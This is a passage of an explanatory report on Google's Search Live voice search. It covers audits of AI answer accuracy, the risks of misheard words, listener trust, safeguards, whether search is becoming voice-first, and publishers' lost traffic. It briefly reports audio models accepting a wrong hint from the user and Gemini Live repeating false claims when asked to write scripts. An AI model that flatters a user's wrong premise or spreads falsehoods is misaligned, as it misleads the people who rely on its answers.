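| Wrong summary of a good source | The page gives a dilution for a hose sprayer, and the answer gives it for a watering can | Nothing, unless they open the page |
| Dropped detail | The answer leaves out a warning to keep pets off the grass | Nothing, because a missing warning leaves no gap in the speech |

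Even the newest models sometimes add claims that the source does not support when they summarise a document. Vectara publishes a leaderboard of how often models do this. On 22 October 2026, the rates for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%, according to *GauntletScore* (2026). A newer model is not necessarily more faithful to the source, since Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Search Live uses different versions of Gemini, so its rate could be higher or lower.

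The user can also introduce an error by suggesting a wrong answer. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) tested how easily such hints mislead audio models. Instructions spoken in a synthetic voice made the models more likely to accept a wrong hint, but did not clearly change how readily the models accepted a correct one. Asking "What plant is this?" is therefore probably safer than asking "This is clover, isn't it?"

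### How one misheard word can change the answer

Suppose a man making breakfast for his mother asks Search Live, "Is it normal for hydralazine to make her sleepy?" Hydralazine lowers blood pressure. Hydroxyzine, which sounds similar, is an antihistamine that often causes drowsiness.

If the model mistakes "hydralazine" for "hydroxyzine", the answer will be wrong even if every later step works perfectly. The system would search for the side effects of hydroxyzine, find good medical pages and summarise them correctly. The man would hear that sleepiness is common. But sleepiness is not a typical effect of hydralazine, and it could mean that his mother's blood pressure is too low. The answer would reassure him when he should call a doctor or pharmacist.

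Grounding does not catch this error, because the pages support the answer about hydroxyzine. Fan-out does not help either if every search contains the wrong name. The voice may repeat the name, but the man expects to hear "hydralazine" and may not notice the difference. He would be more likely to notice it in writing.

He could make the mistake less likely by asking about "her blood pressure tablet, hydralazine", which gives the model a second clue. He could also ask what the drug is for. If Search Live answers that it treats itching and anxiety, he will know it has the wrong drug.

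### Audits of Google's written answers

Most researchers have tested AI Overviews, which also use Gemini and Google's search results. Some measured whether the answers were true, and others whether the cited pages supported them. These measures can give different results because a cited page may be wrong, or a true answer may link to pages that don't support it.

The largest of these audits took place around the time of Search Live's expansion. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an AI Overview. They divided the overviews into 98,020 claims, compared each claim with the cited pages, and found that 11.0% lacked support. For 7.0%, none of the pages mentioned the claim. For 2.7%, a page contradicted it, and for 1.4%, the pages disagreed with one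 another.

The true share of unsupported claims may be lower, because the researchers did not read the social media and video pages that some overviews cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%.

Oumi, a company that offers tools for building AI models, tested AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times. It used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions compiled by OpenAI. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that about 91% of 1,609 overviews contained the right answer. But only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources, and a third of individual claims lacked support. Oumi compared the claims with the particular passages Google's links pointed to, whereas Xu and colleagues used the pages' full text, which probably explains part of the difference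 between their results.

Oumi also compared two generations of Gemini on the same 158 questions. The share of correct answers rose from 89% with Gemini 2 to 94% with Gemini 3, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%, which made the answers harder to verify.

Google replied that the study had "serious holes", as quoted in The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), because SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Webb answered that Gemini models' scores on a corrected version made by Google are within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA scores. Errors in the questions therefore probably explain only part of the 9% of answers that were wrong. Google's objection about typical searches is stronger, because OpenAI chose the questions to be difficult.

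Results were much worse for health questions. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues gave Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). For each question, physicians had listed what a good answer should include and avoid. An AI model used these lists to grade the overviews, which earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness.

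Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, so the score does not mean that almost half of the answers were false. But for 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians had named at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of these overviews contained such a claim. The overviews did better on emergencies, recommending care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases.

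Missing content may be an even bigger problem in speech, because spoken answers are probably shorter and leave less room for warnings. The average overview had 283 words, which would take almost two minutes to read aloud at 150 words per minute. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) had earlier examined 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy. According to Agnoli and colleagues, the vast majority of the AI Overviews in that audit lacked basic medical safeguards.

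Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements they could check. Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of claims about health, the highest share of any subject. The two teams used different AI models to check the claims and very different questions. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, mostly a few words long, while the HealthBench questions used by Agnoli and colleagues averaged 44 words. People may well speak to Search Live in longer sentences than they would type, so the lower figure could be more relevant to spoken health questions.

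Agnoli and colleagues also found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. This may be because Gemini writes the answer mostly from what it learned in training and the system finds matching links afterwards, but the study could not establish whether this happens. If Search Live works that way, its links are further reading rather than the basis of the answer.

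Common Sense Media found that AI Mode rejected the premise of about 80% of questions that assumed something false, such as a Senate vote that had not taken place, while AI Overviews did so about half the time. Results for AI Overviews may therefore make Search Live look worse than it is.

When AI Mode was wrong about recent news, it usually identified the subject correctly but got details wrong. During a disease outbreak, both features named the correct disease but gave incorrect case numbers. Both also sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that had closed in 2023, which a listener would have no reason to suspect until they called.

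Common Sense Media checked more than 2,100 citations from the two features. It classed 30% as high-quality sources, such as government agencies and universities, while 29% led to platforms such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube. A forum is a poor source for a question about a child's fever, though it can be a good one for something like a noisy boiler.

In another test, in July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked 30 questions based on deliberately false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots rejected the stories about three-quarters of the time on average, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Google's AI Overviews rejected them most of the time. But taken together, the AI summaries of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo left the stories unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did.

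Google told NPR that its products had performed well, but it disagreed with the method. It called the questions rare and argued that many of the "failed" answers offered useful context and links. That defence is reasonable for written answers, but links don't help someone who only hears the reply.

### Tests of spoken answers

NewsGuard has also tested voice products, including Gemini Live but not Search Live. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) used 20 false claims about health, politics and world news. They tested each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request for a script that presented it as fact. Gemini Live repeated the falsehood in 14 of 60 cases, or 23%.

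The overall figure overstates the risk for search, because nine of the 14 failures came from the requests for scripts. Gemini Live failed on one of the 20 neutral questions (5%), according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*. That leaves four failures among the 20 questions that assumed the claim was true. Asking whether something happened was therefore safer than asking why it happened, although 20 questions of each kind are too few for a precise estimate.

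Amazon's Alexa+ repeated none of the 60 falsehoods, so a voice assistant can do better. Amazon pointed to its partnerships with news organisations and its safeguards against harmful or inaccurate content. Google did not respond to NewsGuard's requests for comment.

These results are weak evidence about Search Live in its current form. Blachez and colleagues published them in February 2026, a month before Google released Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and Gemini Live may use web pages differently from Search Live. AI Mode is a better guide to the sources Search Live finds, because Search Live works inside it. But tests with typed questions leave out misheard words, misread camera pictures and details dropped from speech. Search Live would therefore probably do somewhat worse than typed AI Mode on the same questions.

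The audits also provide little evidence about most of the languages that Google added in March. Agnoli and colleagues and NPR tested in English, while Xu and colleagues and Common Sense Media tested in the United States. The model may understand Wolof less well than English, and there are fewer web pages in Wolof. Google acknowledges that a shortage of good pages on a subject, which it calls a "data void", can lead to lower-quality information. The system could search in English and translate the result, but Google has not said whether Search Live does this.

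Trials of Search Live itself have been informal. In TechRadar's *I tried Google’s new Search Live feature*, the reviewer asked for summer reading and ended up arguing with the voice about its favourite books. The review conveys how the conversation feels, but not how often the answers are correct. None of the three tests in Google DeepMind's model card measures the factual accuracy of answers based on web searches either.

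### Do listeners notice mistakes?

None of these audits compared people who heard an answer with people who read it, so they do not show whether listeners miss more errors, remember fewer sources or trust a fluent voice too much. Related research gives some reason for concern.

Blind people often rely on spoken descriptions that they cannot check by eye. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), a study of a map that uses sound and touch, reviews earlier research on this problem. In one study, when blind and low-vision participants believed a recognition tool's result, they were almost as certain when it was wrong as when it was right. Other research found that blind users of image description tools often blamed mistakes on their own photographs.

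Someone who uses Search Live while driving a screw or stirring a sauce is briefly in a similar position. They may act on the answer before they can look at the phone. The comparison has limits, because many blind people have far more experience with spoken technology than a typical Search Live user.

People may also follow an assistant they do not trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gave participants feedback on an assistant's advice over four introductory rounds. When the assistant was unhelpful, the rate at which it persuaded people who disagreed with it fell from 56% to 35%. But in the final round it succeeded 61% of the time, even though participants rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. This evidence concerns trust in assistants generally and does not show that a voice makes the problem worse.

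Google does not say that the voice names its sources, so a listener who never looks at the phone may have none to remember. Readers of an AI Overview have the links in front of them, though they rarely check it against its sources, according to Agnoli and colleagues.

### Google's safeguards when hands and eyes are busy

Google warns on the Search Live help page that responses may include mistakes. For AI Mode, it recommends checking important information in more than one place, opening the links and asking several versions of the question. Most of this advice assumes the user can see and touch the screen.

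But Google promotes Search Live for situations where that is difficult. Ma recommended it for multitasking, and Google presented the worldwide version as a way to get help when typing is impractical. The table shows how much each safeguard helps in three situations.

| Safeguard | Hands and eyes free | Hands busy, screen in view | Hands and eyes busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web links | The user can open and read them | The user may see the sources but cannot open them | No help |
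| Transcript | The user can reread the answer, but the conversation ends | No help, because it requires a tap | No help |
| Written warning | The user can read it | The user can read it if it is on the screen | No help |
| Links instead of an answer | The user can choose a page | The user can see that there is no written answer | Depends on what the voice tells them |
| Asking again | Helps | Helps | Helps |

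Captions like those in Gemini Live would help someone who is cooking and can see the phone but not easily touch it. The visual output that Google is adding with Gemini 4 Live may help too. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced changes in May 2026 to how AI Mode and AI Overviews show links. Clearer links help only people who are looking at the phone.

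Showing links when confidence is low works well on a page, because the user can read one of the results. Google has not explained what Search Live does when its confidence is low. It could tell the user it has not found a reliable answer, which would be more useful than a guess. Common Sense Media found the fallback to links unpredictable even in typed AI Mode. On sensitive topics, similar messages could produce an answer with a helpline, a list of links of mixed quality, or no response.

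Asking again is the only one of these safeguards that works entirely by voice. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer when the user asks them to look at the evidence again. A second answer can also show that the first was unreliable. When Common Sense Media repeated history questions in AI Overviews and AI Mode, 43% of the repeated questions produced materially different answers.

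If the gardener asks twice and hears two different dilutions, they know to read the label. Two matching answers are weaker evidence, because the model may have misheard the same word or used the same poor source both times. If the man asking about his mother's tablets repeats his question, he could get the same reassurance about the wrong drug. He would do better to read the name on the packet and call the pharmacist.

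## Whether search is becoming voice-first

Most people still type their searches. By Google's count, one in five searches in AI Mode used voice, images or documents in October 2026. Google has not published how many people use Search Live. The feature is useful when someone cannot easily type, but there is little sign that speaking and listening are replacing typing and reading. Google's latest changes to Search Live also give users more to read.

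### What counts as voice-first

In voice-first search, people mainly ask by speaking and get answers by listening. Google has accepted spoken queries on phones since 2008, but ordinary voice search is not voice-first because it answers with a page of results to read. The version of Search Live that Google released worldwide in March 2026 is voice-first because it keeps the microphone open and answers aloud, with links on the screen as an extra.

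Some searches mix voice and text, which makes them harder to classify. Someone might ask Search Live about hotels and then spend ten minutes reading the links, or a blind person might type a query and have software read the results aloud. Neither search is voice-first under the strict definition.

A product can be voice-first without changing how people search in general. In March, Google presented Search Live as a feature for moments when typing a query "just won't cut it", which implies that typing is fine the rest of the time. For search as a whole to become voice-first, spoken questions with spoken answers would have to make up a large and growing share of all searches.

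People who expect search to become voice-first usually rely on some combination of four claims: that people will speak once the technology is good enough, that speech helps the many people for whom typing works badly, that sound alone can convey an answer, and that websites will keep supplying the information. The second claim is the best supported. The others have serious problems, and an earlier forecast based mainly on the first was badly wrong.

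### The forecast for 2020

At a meetup in September 2014, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that within five years half of queries would use "speech or images", according to Price (2014), in *AI Expert Predicts Half of Web Searches Will Soon be Speech*. For several years, marketing articles misreported this as a prediction that half of all searches would be spoken by 2020.

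Ng called speech and images "a much more natural way to communicate", Dataconomy reported. Baidu was then using deep learning to improve voice and image search, so Ng knew the technology well but also had a commercial interest in it. About 10% of Baidu's queries were spoken at the time, and a much smaller share used images, according to a Fast Company interview quoted by Adviso, a Canadian marketing agency. For the forecast to come true, the combined share had to grow almost fivefold in five years.

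SISTRIX, which makes search analysis software, traced how the forecast spread. Mary Meeker, an analyst at the investment firm Kleiner Perkins, quoted Ng in her widely read *Internet Trends* report. Marketers later credited the figure to comScore, which measures online audiences. SISTRIX did not find the forecast in comScore's study *The Future of Voice*, and comScore has said it never published it.

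The familiar version of the forecast was circulating by November 2016. A tweet reproduced by the marketing agency Edit credits comScore with the forecast that "50% of all searches will be voice searches by 2020". This version no longer mentioned images, and its deadline was a year later than the original. It also seemed to come from a neutral measurement company rather than from an executive whose employer was building voice search. Even the polling company YouGov credited it to comScore.

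Voice did not come close to making up half of searches. ICS-digital's *Voice Search Won't Take Over by 2020* cites estimates that it made up about 13% in 2019 and calculates that people would have had to make another 1.3 billion spoken queries a day to reach 50%. Those estimates are rough because Google did not publish the share.

The same article reports an Adobe survey in which 48% of American adults said they used voice for general web searches. This figure does not confirm a forecast about the share of searches that are spoken, because it counts people rather than searches. Someone who makes one spoken search a week and types fifty counts toward the 48%, although only about 2% of their searches are spoken.

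Ng's original forecast, which counted image searches as well as voice, came closer but was also wrong. Google was handling more than 50 billion visual searches a month in October 2026. That is about 12% of its total, based on the 5 trillion searches a year that Google reported in 2025, and the share is probably lower now that people search more. Twelve years after the forecast, voice and image searches are far from half the total even in AI Mode, which Google built for long conversations and many kinds of input.

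### Will people speak once the system is good enough?

Google has published three similar figures for AI Mode in 2026, each with a slightly different definition.

| Date | Share of AI Mode searches | What Google counted |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Nearly one in six | Voice or images |
| May 2026 | More than one in six, in the United States | Everything other than text, including video |
| October 2026 | One in five | Voice, images or documents |

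The first figure comes from Google's *Q4 earnings call*, the second from Google's *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.*, and the third from the October earnings call, as reported in Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. The figures suggest that people are slowly moving away from text alone. But the October figure includes documents, which Google did not mention when it gave the February figure, so part of the increase may come from people uploading files.

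None of the three gives a separate number for voice searches. Images may account for most of the growth. Google reported in May that searches with images had been growing by more than 40% a month. AI Mode searches as a whole had more than doubled every quarter, which requires growth of at least 26% a month. If searches with images were growing faster than the total, the share of spoken searches could have stayed the same or fallen while the share of all non-text searches rose.

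Mohan (2026), in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S*, wrote that more than one in six searches in the United States used voice or images, but the report that the post summarises gives this May figure only for AI Mode. The report is probably right, because its figure closely matches the February one. Applying the figure to all searches would make speech look much more common. People who choose AI Mode may be more willing than others to try speaking or using the camera, so the share across all of Google Search could be quite different.

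Google also does not explain how it counts a conversation. Gadget Hacks notes that Google did not specify in its earnings remarks whether each follow-up in AI Mode is a separate query, or whether spoken and visual inputs count the same way as typed ones. Suppose one person has a ten-turn conversation in Search Live and ten others each type a single question. If Google counts every turn, half of these searches are spoken, even though only one of the eleven people spoke.

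The length of questions is also weak evidence for a move to speech. Google's average AI Mode search is three times as long as a traditional one, and people tend to speak in full sentences, but spoken questions cannot explain most of the increase. Suppose that every non-text search in May, a sixth of the total, was spoken, and that typed questions in AI Mode were no longer than traditional searches. To bring the average up to three times, spoken questions would have to be 13 times as long as a traditional search, or 52 words if a traditional search is four words. It is much more likely that people are typing longer questions because AI Mode can answer them.

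India offers better evidence. Google has more users of voice and visual search there than in any other country, and it calls people in India "power users" of such searches. But India's population is so large that it could lead in numbers without having an unusually high proportion of these users. Google has not published the share of Indian searches that are spoken, or how that share changed when Search Live arrived.

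Google has not published how many people use Search Live, how many conversations they have or how many minutes they spend on it. Its May report mentions only people "going Live with Search". AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users by then, but it is unclear how many of them used Search Live in the Google app, or how often. When PPC Land covered the expansion in March, it cited a 65% annual rise in visual searches and the 1.5 billion monthly users of Google Lens as signs of the same trend. But both figures were from 2025, and most Lens searches may well involve no speech, as when someone photographs a pair of shoes to find out where to buy them.

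Usage figures give a broader reason to doubt that poor technology held people back from searching by voice. Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2014, when about a tenth of Baidu's queries were spoken. If quality had been the main obstacle, the share of spoken queries should have risen sharply. But the rough estimate for 2019 was 13%, and voice, images and documents together made up 20% of AI Mode searches in 2026. These figures come from different services and are only loosely comparable, but they do not suggest a sharp rise. Recognition is still poor in some languages and noisy places, so the argument is weaker for a Telugu speaker than for an English speaker at home.

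Having other people nearby is probably a bigger obstacle to voice search. In a 2018 survey of 1,000 Americans by the consultancy PwC, 74% used the voice assistant on their phone at home. Participants in its focus groups said they preferred privacy when speaking to an assistant, and doing so in public "just looks weird". The survey is old, and habits may have changed now that so many people talk to chatbots. But a faster or more natural voice does not help someone on a train who would rather type a question about a rash than ask it aloud in front of strangers.

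### People for whom typing works badly

Speech has a much clearer advantage for people who cannot read or write well. UNESCO estimated that about 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy skills in 2024. Many others can read but type slowly in their language, especially on a phone keyboard designed mainly for another script.

Medhi and colleagues (2011) ran usability tests of phone interfaces for people with little education, with 58 participants in India. Participants strongly preferred the designs without text. They worked faster and needed less help with a spoken-dialogue system, but completed more tasks with one that combined pictures and recorded speech. The phones and speech systems were primitive by today's standards, but the result suggests that people who cannot read may do best with speech and pictures together. Search Live, with its camera and new visuals, is closer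 to that combination than to voice alone.

Search Live also requires some reading, even though its conversations are spoken. A user has to install the Google app, find the Live icon and, if they want to keep talking while the phone is locked, change a setting described in writing. The web links are of little use to someone who cannot read them, so the people who gain most from a spoken answer may have the fewest ways to check it. A relative could set up the phone but would not be there to help with every question.

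Before Search Live, blind people could already search Google with screen readers, which read out what is on the screen. Many experienced users set them to speak much faster than normal conversation. Typing on a touchscreen is more difficult. Azenkot and Lee (2013) tested eight blind people on an iPod and found that they entered 19.5 words a minute by speaking and 4.3 with the on-screen keyboard. Speaking was still very slow because participants spent about 80% of their time reviewing and correcting the text.

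A conversation could remove most of that work. If Search Live understands a question despite a small slip, the user doesn't have to find and correct the wrong word. With the camera, it can also answer questions a screen reader cannot, such as which of two tins contains tomatoes. But the newer version's visual output doesn't help a blind user unless the voice gives the same information.

Voice also suits people who can type but have their hands full. TechRepublic's *Google Search Live Gets a Gemini Audio Upgrade for Smoother Replies* describes repairs and step-by-step instructions as typical uses. Someone kneading dough can ask how long to leave it without having to wash their hands first, and someone under a sink can ask which way to turn a valve.

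People can still be distracted when their hands are free, however. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reported in 2015 that drivers could remain mentally distracted for up to 27 seconds after using voice commands. The systems it tested were much clumsier than Search Live, and a better one might distract drivers less, but a conversation with follow-up questions also lasts longer than a command to change the music.

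All this shows that spoken search can be very valuable to some people, and to many more for a few minutes a day, but not that most searches will be spoken. Someone who asks Search Live for help with a recipe because their hands are dirty may still type a search for a holiday afterwards.

### Can sound carry the whole answer?

Speaking is faster than typing, but it takes longer to hear words than to read them. In a 2016 study by researchers from Stanford University, the University of Washington and Baidu, people entered short English messages on a phone at roughly 150 words a minute by speaking, about three times as fast as by typing. In a much larger online study by Palin and colleagues (2019), about 37,000 volunteers typed on their phones at an average of 36 words a minute. Brysbaert (2019) reviewed studies of silent reading and put the average for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute,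 compared with about 150 for ordinary speech.

These rates can be used to estimate how long it takes to ask a 12-word question and take in a 100-word answer. The table excludes the system's response time.

| How the user asks and receives | Asking | Receiving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks and listens | 5 seconds | 40 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Types and reads | 20 seconds | 25 seconds | 45 seconds |
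| Speaks and reads | 5 seconds | 25 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Types and listens | 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

In this example, a fully spoken exchange takes as long as a fully written one. Speaking is faster if the answer is shorter. A user who speaks and listens saves about 12 seconds on a 20-word answer but loses about 27 seconds on a 283-word answer, the average length of the written AI Overviews in a health study from September 2026.

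Most of what this simple estimate leaves out favours reading. A reader can skip the introduction to find the price or go back to a number, while a listener has to wait for the relevant part, remember it and ask again if they missed it. Search Live can shorten its answers to save time, but then it leaves things out. But someone who types slowly or reads with difficulty would gain much more from speech than the averages suggest, and some listeners are comfortable with a faster voice.

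Speaking a question and reading the answer is fastest when the answer is longer than a few words. Voice search and the AI Mode microphone already work roughly this way, and neither is voice-first.

The type of question matters as well as its length. The answer to "When does the chemist close?" is a few words that anyone can remember. A comparison of four washing machines by price, capacity, noise and energy use contains 16 facts, which a listener would struggle to remember, while a reader could easily find the quietest machine in a table. A map is even harder to replace with speech, because a list of turns does not show where a street is in relation to the river.

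The Edit article that reproduced the tweet about 2020 also cited a forecast by the research company Gartner that 30% of web browsing sessions would take place without a screen by that year. But Amazon, which began selling its Echo speakers without screens in 2014, added a model with a screen, the Echo Show, in 2017.

### Google adds more to look at

Google's changes to Search Live between August and December 2026 make it easier to start a spoken conversation, but also easier to read the answer. Some were only tests, which Google may never release.

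*Google’s voice search redesign could make its AI search tools easier* (Mehrotra, 2026) reported in August that Google was testing a toolbar that lets users swipe between regular search, AI Mode, Search Live and song search. This could help voice search users who have never noticed the Live icon. It could also lead more people to speak a question and read an AI Mode answer, since AI Mode would be as easy to reach as regular search.

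The next test changed Search Live's camera view, which fills the screen and can make some of the controls hard to see. In a beta version of the Google app, Android Authority's writers turned on an unfinished design that lets the user shrink the picture and move it between the corners of the screen. In *Google app's Search Live is gearing up for a design overhaul*, Rao and AssembleDebug (2026) wrote in October that the aim was to bring the focus back to the answers. A smaller picture doesn't help someone who is only listening, so the change makes most sense if Google expects people to read while they talk.

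The transcript button was missing from that design. Rao and AssembleDebug could not tell whether Google had removed it or planned to put it in a menu. Transcripts were still available from AI Mode history. If Google removed the button, a user who missed a number in the spoken answer would need more steps to find it in writing.

In November, the same writers found an unfinished speaker button that would silence Search Live's voice without turning down the whole phone. The existing Mute button turns off the user's microphone instead. *Google's testing a faster way to share your files with AI Mode* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) suggests that the speaker button would be particularly useful in quiet places. A student in a library or a parent beside a sleeping baby could quietly ask a question and read the reply. With the voice off, though, Search Live would no longer be voice-first, because users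 would speak their questions but read the answers.

The button would make little sense if the screen showed only links. With Gemini 4 Live on 2 December, Search Live began generating text and visuals to accompany its spoken answers, Schwartz reports. Google's examples are product comparisons, local results and step-by-step instructions, which work badly as speech alone. Google calls the visuals "glanceable", so it seems to expect people to keep talking and look at the phone occasionally.

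The user can now hear which washing machine is the quietest and check the prices of the others on the screen. Someone assembling a shelf can look back at step four without interrupting step five. The change improves Search Live, but with it Google effectively concedes that many answers need a screen. Google could still argue that the voice leads the conversation and the screen only supports it. That depends on how much people look at the screen, and Google has published nothing on this so soon after the launch.

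### What rival assistants offer

ChatGPT's voice mode has been able to search the web since December 2024. In November 2025, OpenAI moved it into the ordinary chat window, where the user can talk while the written answer, images and maps appear. Two of the best-known products for spoken questions, ChatGPT and Search Live, therefore now combine voice with a screen. The main difference is that ChatGPT is a general assistant, so a conversation that starts with a web search can continue with a draft letter or a piece of code.

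Amazon's Alexa+ is closer to the strict definition when it runs on an Echo speaker without a screen, because the user only speaks and listens. This works for the weather, a recipe step or a short news question, but the speaker cannot show the sources. Alexa+ can show them on Echo Show devices and in an app.

Google's Gemini Live also competes with Search Live, though its conversations don't usually include web links. For people who mainly want to find and check information, links are still Search Live's clearest advantage over voice-only answers. They are also one of the few ways for users to get from a spoken answer to the website it came from.

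### Will websites keep supplying the answers?

Search Live relies on web pages that people write and update. Many publishers of these pages earn money from visitors through advertising, subscriptions or sales. If AI answers use the pages but send them fewer visitors, some publishers may produce less or withdraw their work.

All the measurements so far concern written AI answers, mostly AI Overviews. Nobody has published a study of how often people open links during a Search Live conversation. Search Live could reduce website visits more than written answers do, because a person who is cooking cannot easily tap a link and someone whose phone is locked does not see one. The reduction could also be smaller, since a person whose hands are busy might not have searched at all without a voice feature, in which case no website loses a visit.

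The Pew Research Center looked at the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits and a link inside the summary in only 1%. When the page had no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. Google objected that Pew had used a flawed method and an unrepresentative set of searches. AI summaries do appear more often for some kinds of question than for others, so people might have clicked less on those pages even without a summary.

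A later experiment largely solves this problem by randomly assigning its 1,065 participants, who used Chrome on a computer. AI Overviews reduced their clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased the number of searches that ended without a click by 34.5%, according to PPC Land (2026). Clicks on advertisements stayed about the same, and participants did not rate their searches as any better with the overviews. This is the strongest evidence that written AI answers themselves reduce visits, but the experiment covered only computers, and Search Live runs on phones.

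Google's main defence is that the remaining clicks are worth more, because the AI answer satisfies people who would have left a page quickly anyway. The experiment did not support this. When the researchers removed the overviews, the additional website visits showed about as much engagement as the others. Google also says, as in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), that Search sends "billions of clicks to sites every day". That may be true, but it does not show whether the total is rising or falling. Southern points out that Google has not disclosed how often people click links in AI Overviews or AI Mode.

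The French publishers' complaint is partly about the same losses. On 11 August 2026, the Alliance de la presse d'information générale, which represents France's general news publishers, asked the French competition authority to enforce commitments Google accepted in 2022. The publishers had been considering action for at least several days, according to *Google's AI overview on course to trigger French antitrust action* (Comte, 2026).

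The Alliance cited an estimate from Arcom, the French regulator of broadcasting and digital communication, that AI summaries had reduced traffic by between 33% and 38%. The estimate referred to other European countries where Google had already introduced the summaries. It could not have measured the effect in France, where the features were less than three weeks old. The range is plausible because it is close to the result of the randomised experiment, but the Alliance's filing does not show that French newspapers had lost a third of their visitors.

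The publishers complained mainly about money and timing. They argued that Google should have negotiated before using their articles in AI answers. Instead, they said, it offered to update their existing licences, and they could refuse only by leaving the AI features and losing visibility. Google's commitments, which run until July 2027, require it to negotiate in good faith. The authority can therefore examine whether Google negotiated properly without first deciding whether French law requires payment for AI answers. It has already fined Google for breaking such commitments, so another fine is a real possibility.

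Publishers can opt out of AI Overviews and AI Mode with a setting that Google developed for the British competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority. Google began testing it on 3 June 2026, the day the regulator issued its order. The setting applies to a whole domain and removes the site's content from both features within one or two days. Search Live is part of AI Mode, so the setting probably covers its spoken answers too, though descriptions of the setting do not mention them. The setting does not stop Google from training models on the content, so site owners have to block that separately.

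A newspaper must currently offer Search Live its whole domain or nothing. This is awkward because an editor may be happy for Search Live to read out tomorrow's weather but not the result of a six-month investigation. Google is due to introduce controls for individual pages in March 2027, which should make it easier to withhold only the work that costs the most to produce.

Even then, a publisher has a reason to stay, because it gains little by leaving on its own. If one newspaper leaves, Search Live can use another paper's report on the same event. The first paper gives up the few clicks it might have received, and its readers may hardly notice. Publishers would have much more power if they left together, as the Alliance recognises in its collective complaint.

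Site owners also have to decide without knowing what they would lose. Search Console, Google's free tool for website owners, began counting clicks and impressions (times a link appeared to a user) from AI Mode in June 2025, and Google added reports on its generative AI features in June 2026. Google has not announced a separate category for Search Live, so a site owner probably cannot tell whether a visitor came from a spoken conversation or a written one. In March, PPC Land noted that the industry had no standard for measuring spoken answers.

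Suppose a gardening website supplies the advice in a thousand Search Live conversations, and twenty people tap its link. If Google adds those visits to the ones from written AI Mode answers, the owner sees twenty more clicks but not the 980 people who listened without visiting. The owner then cannot tell whether spoken answers bring the site a useful number of readers or let Google use its advice without sending any.

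Some sources will hardly be affected. A shelf manufacturer publishes instructions so that customers can assemble the shelf, so it has no reason to mind if they hear the steps from Google. Government offices, hospitals and shops are in a similar position. A café wants Search Live to give people its opening hours, whether or not they visit its website, and can provide those hours to Google directly through a business profile.

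News sites, independent reviewers and specialist blogs depend much more on visits. Bauer Media, a large German publisher, partly blamed AI search when it closed its digital division in Germany in April 2026. If many such publishers do the same, Search Live may still accurately explain how to fix the shelf, but it may have fewer independent reviews to draw on when someone asks whether the shelf was worth buying.
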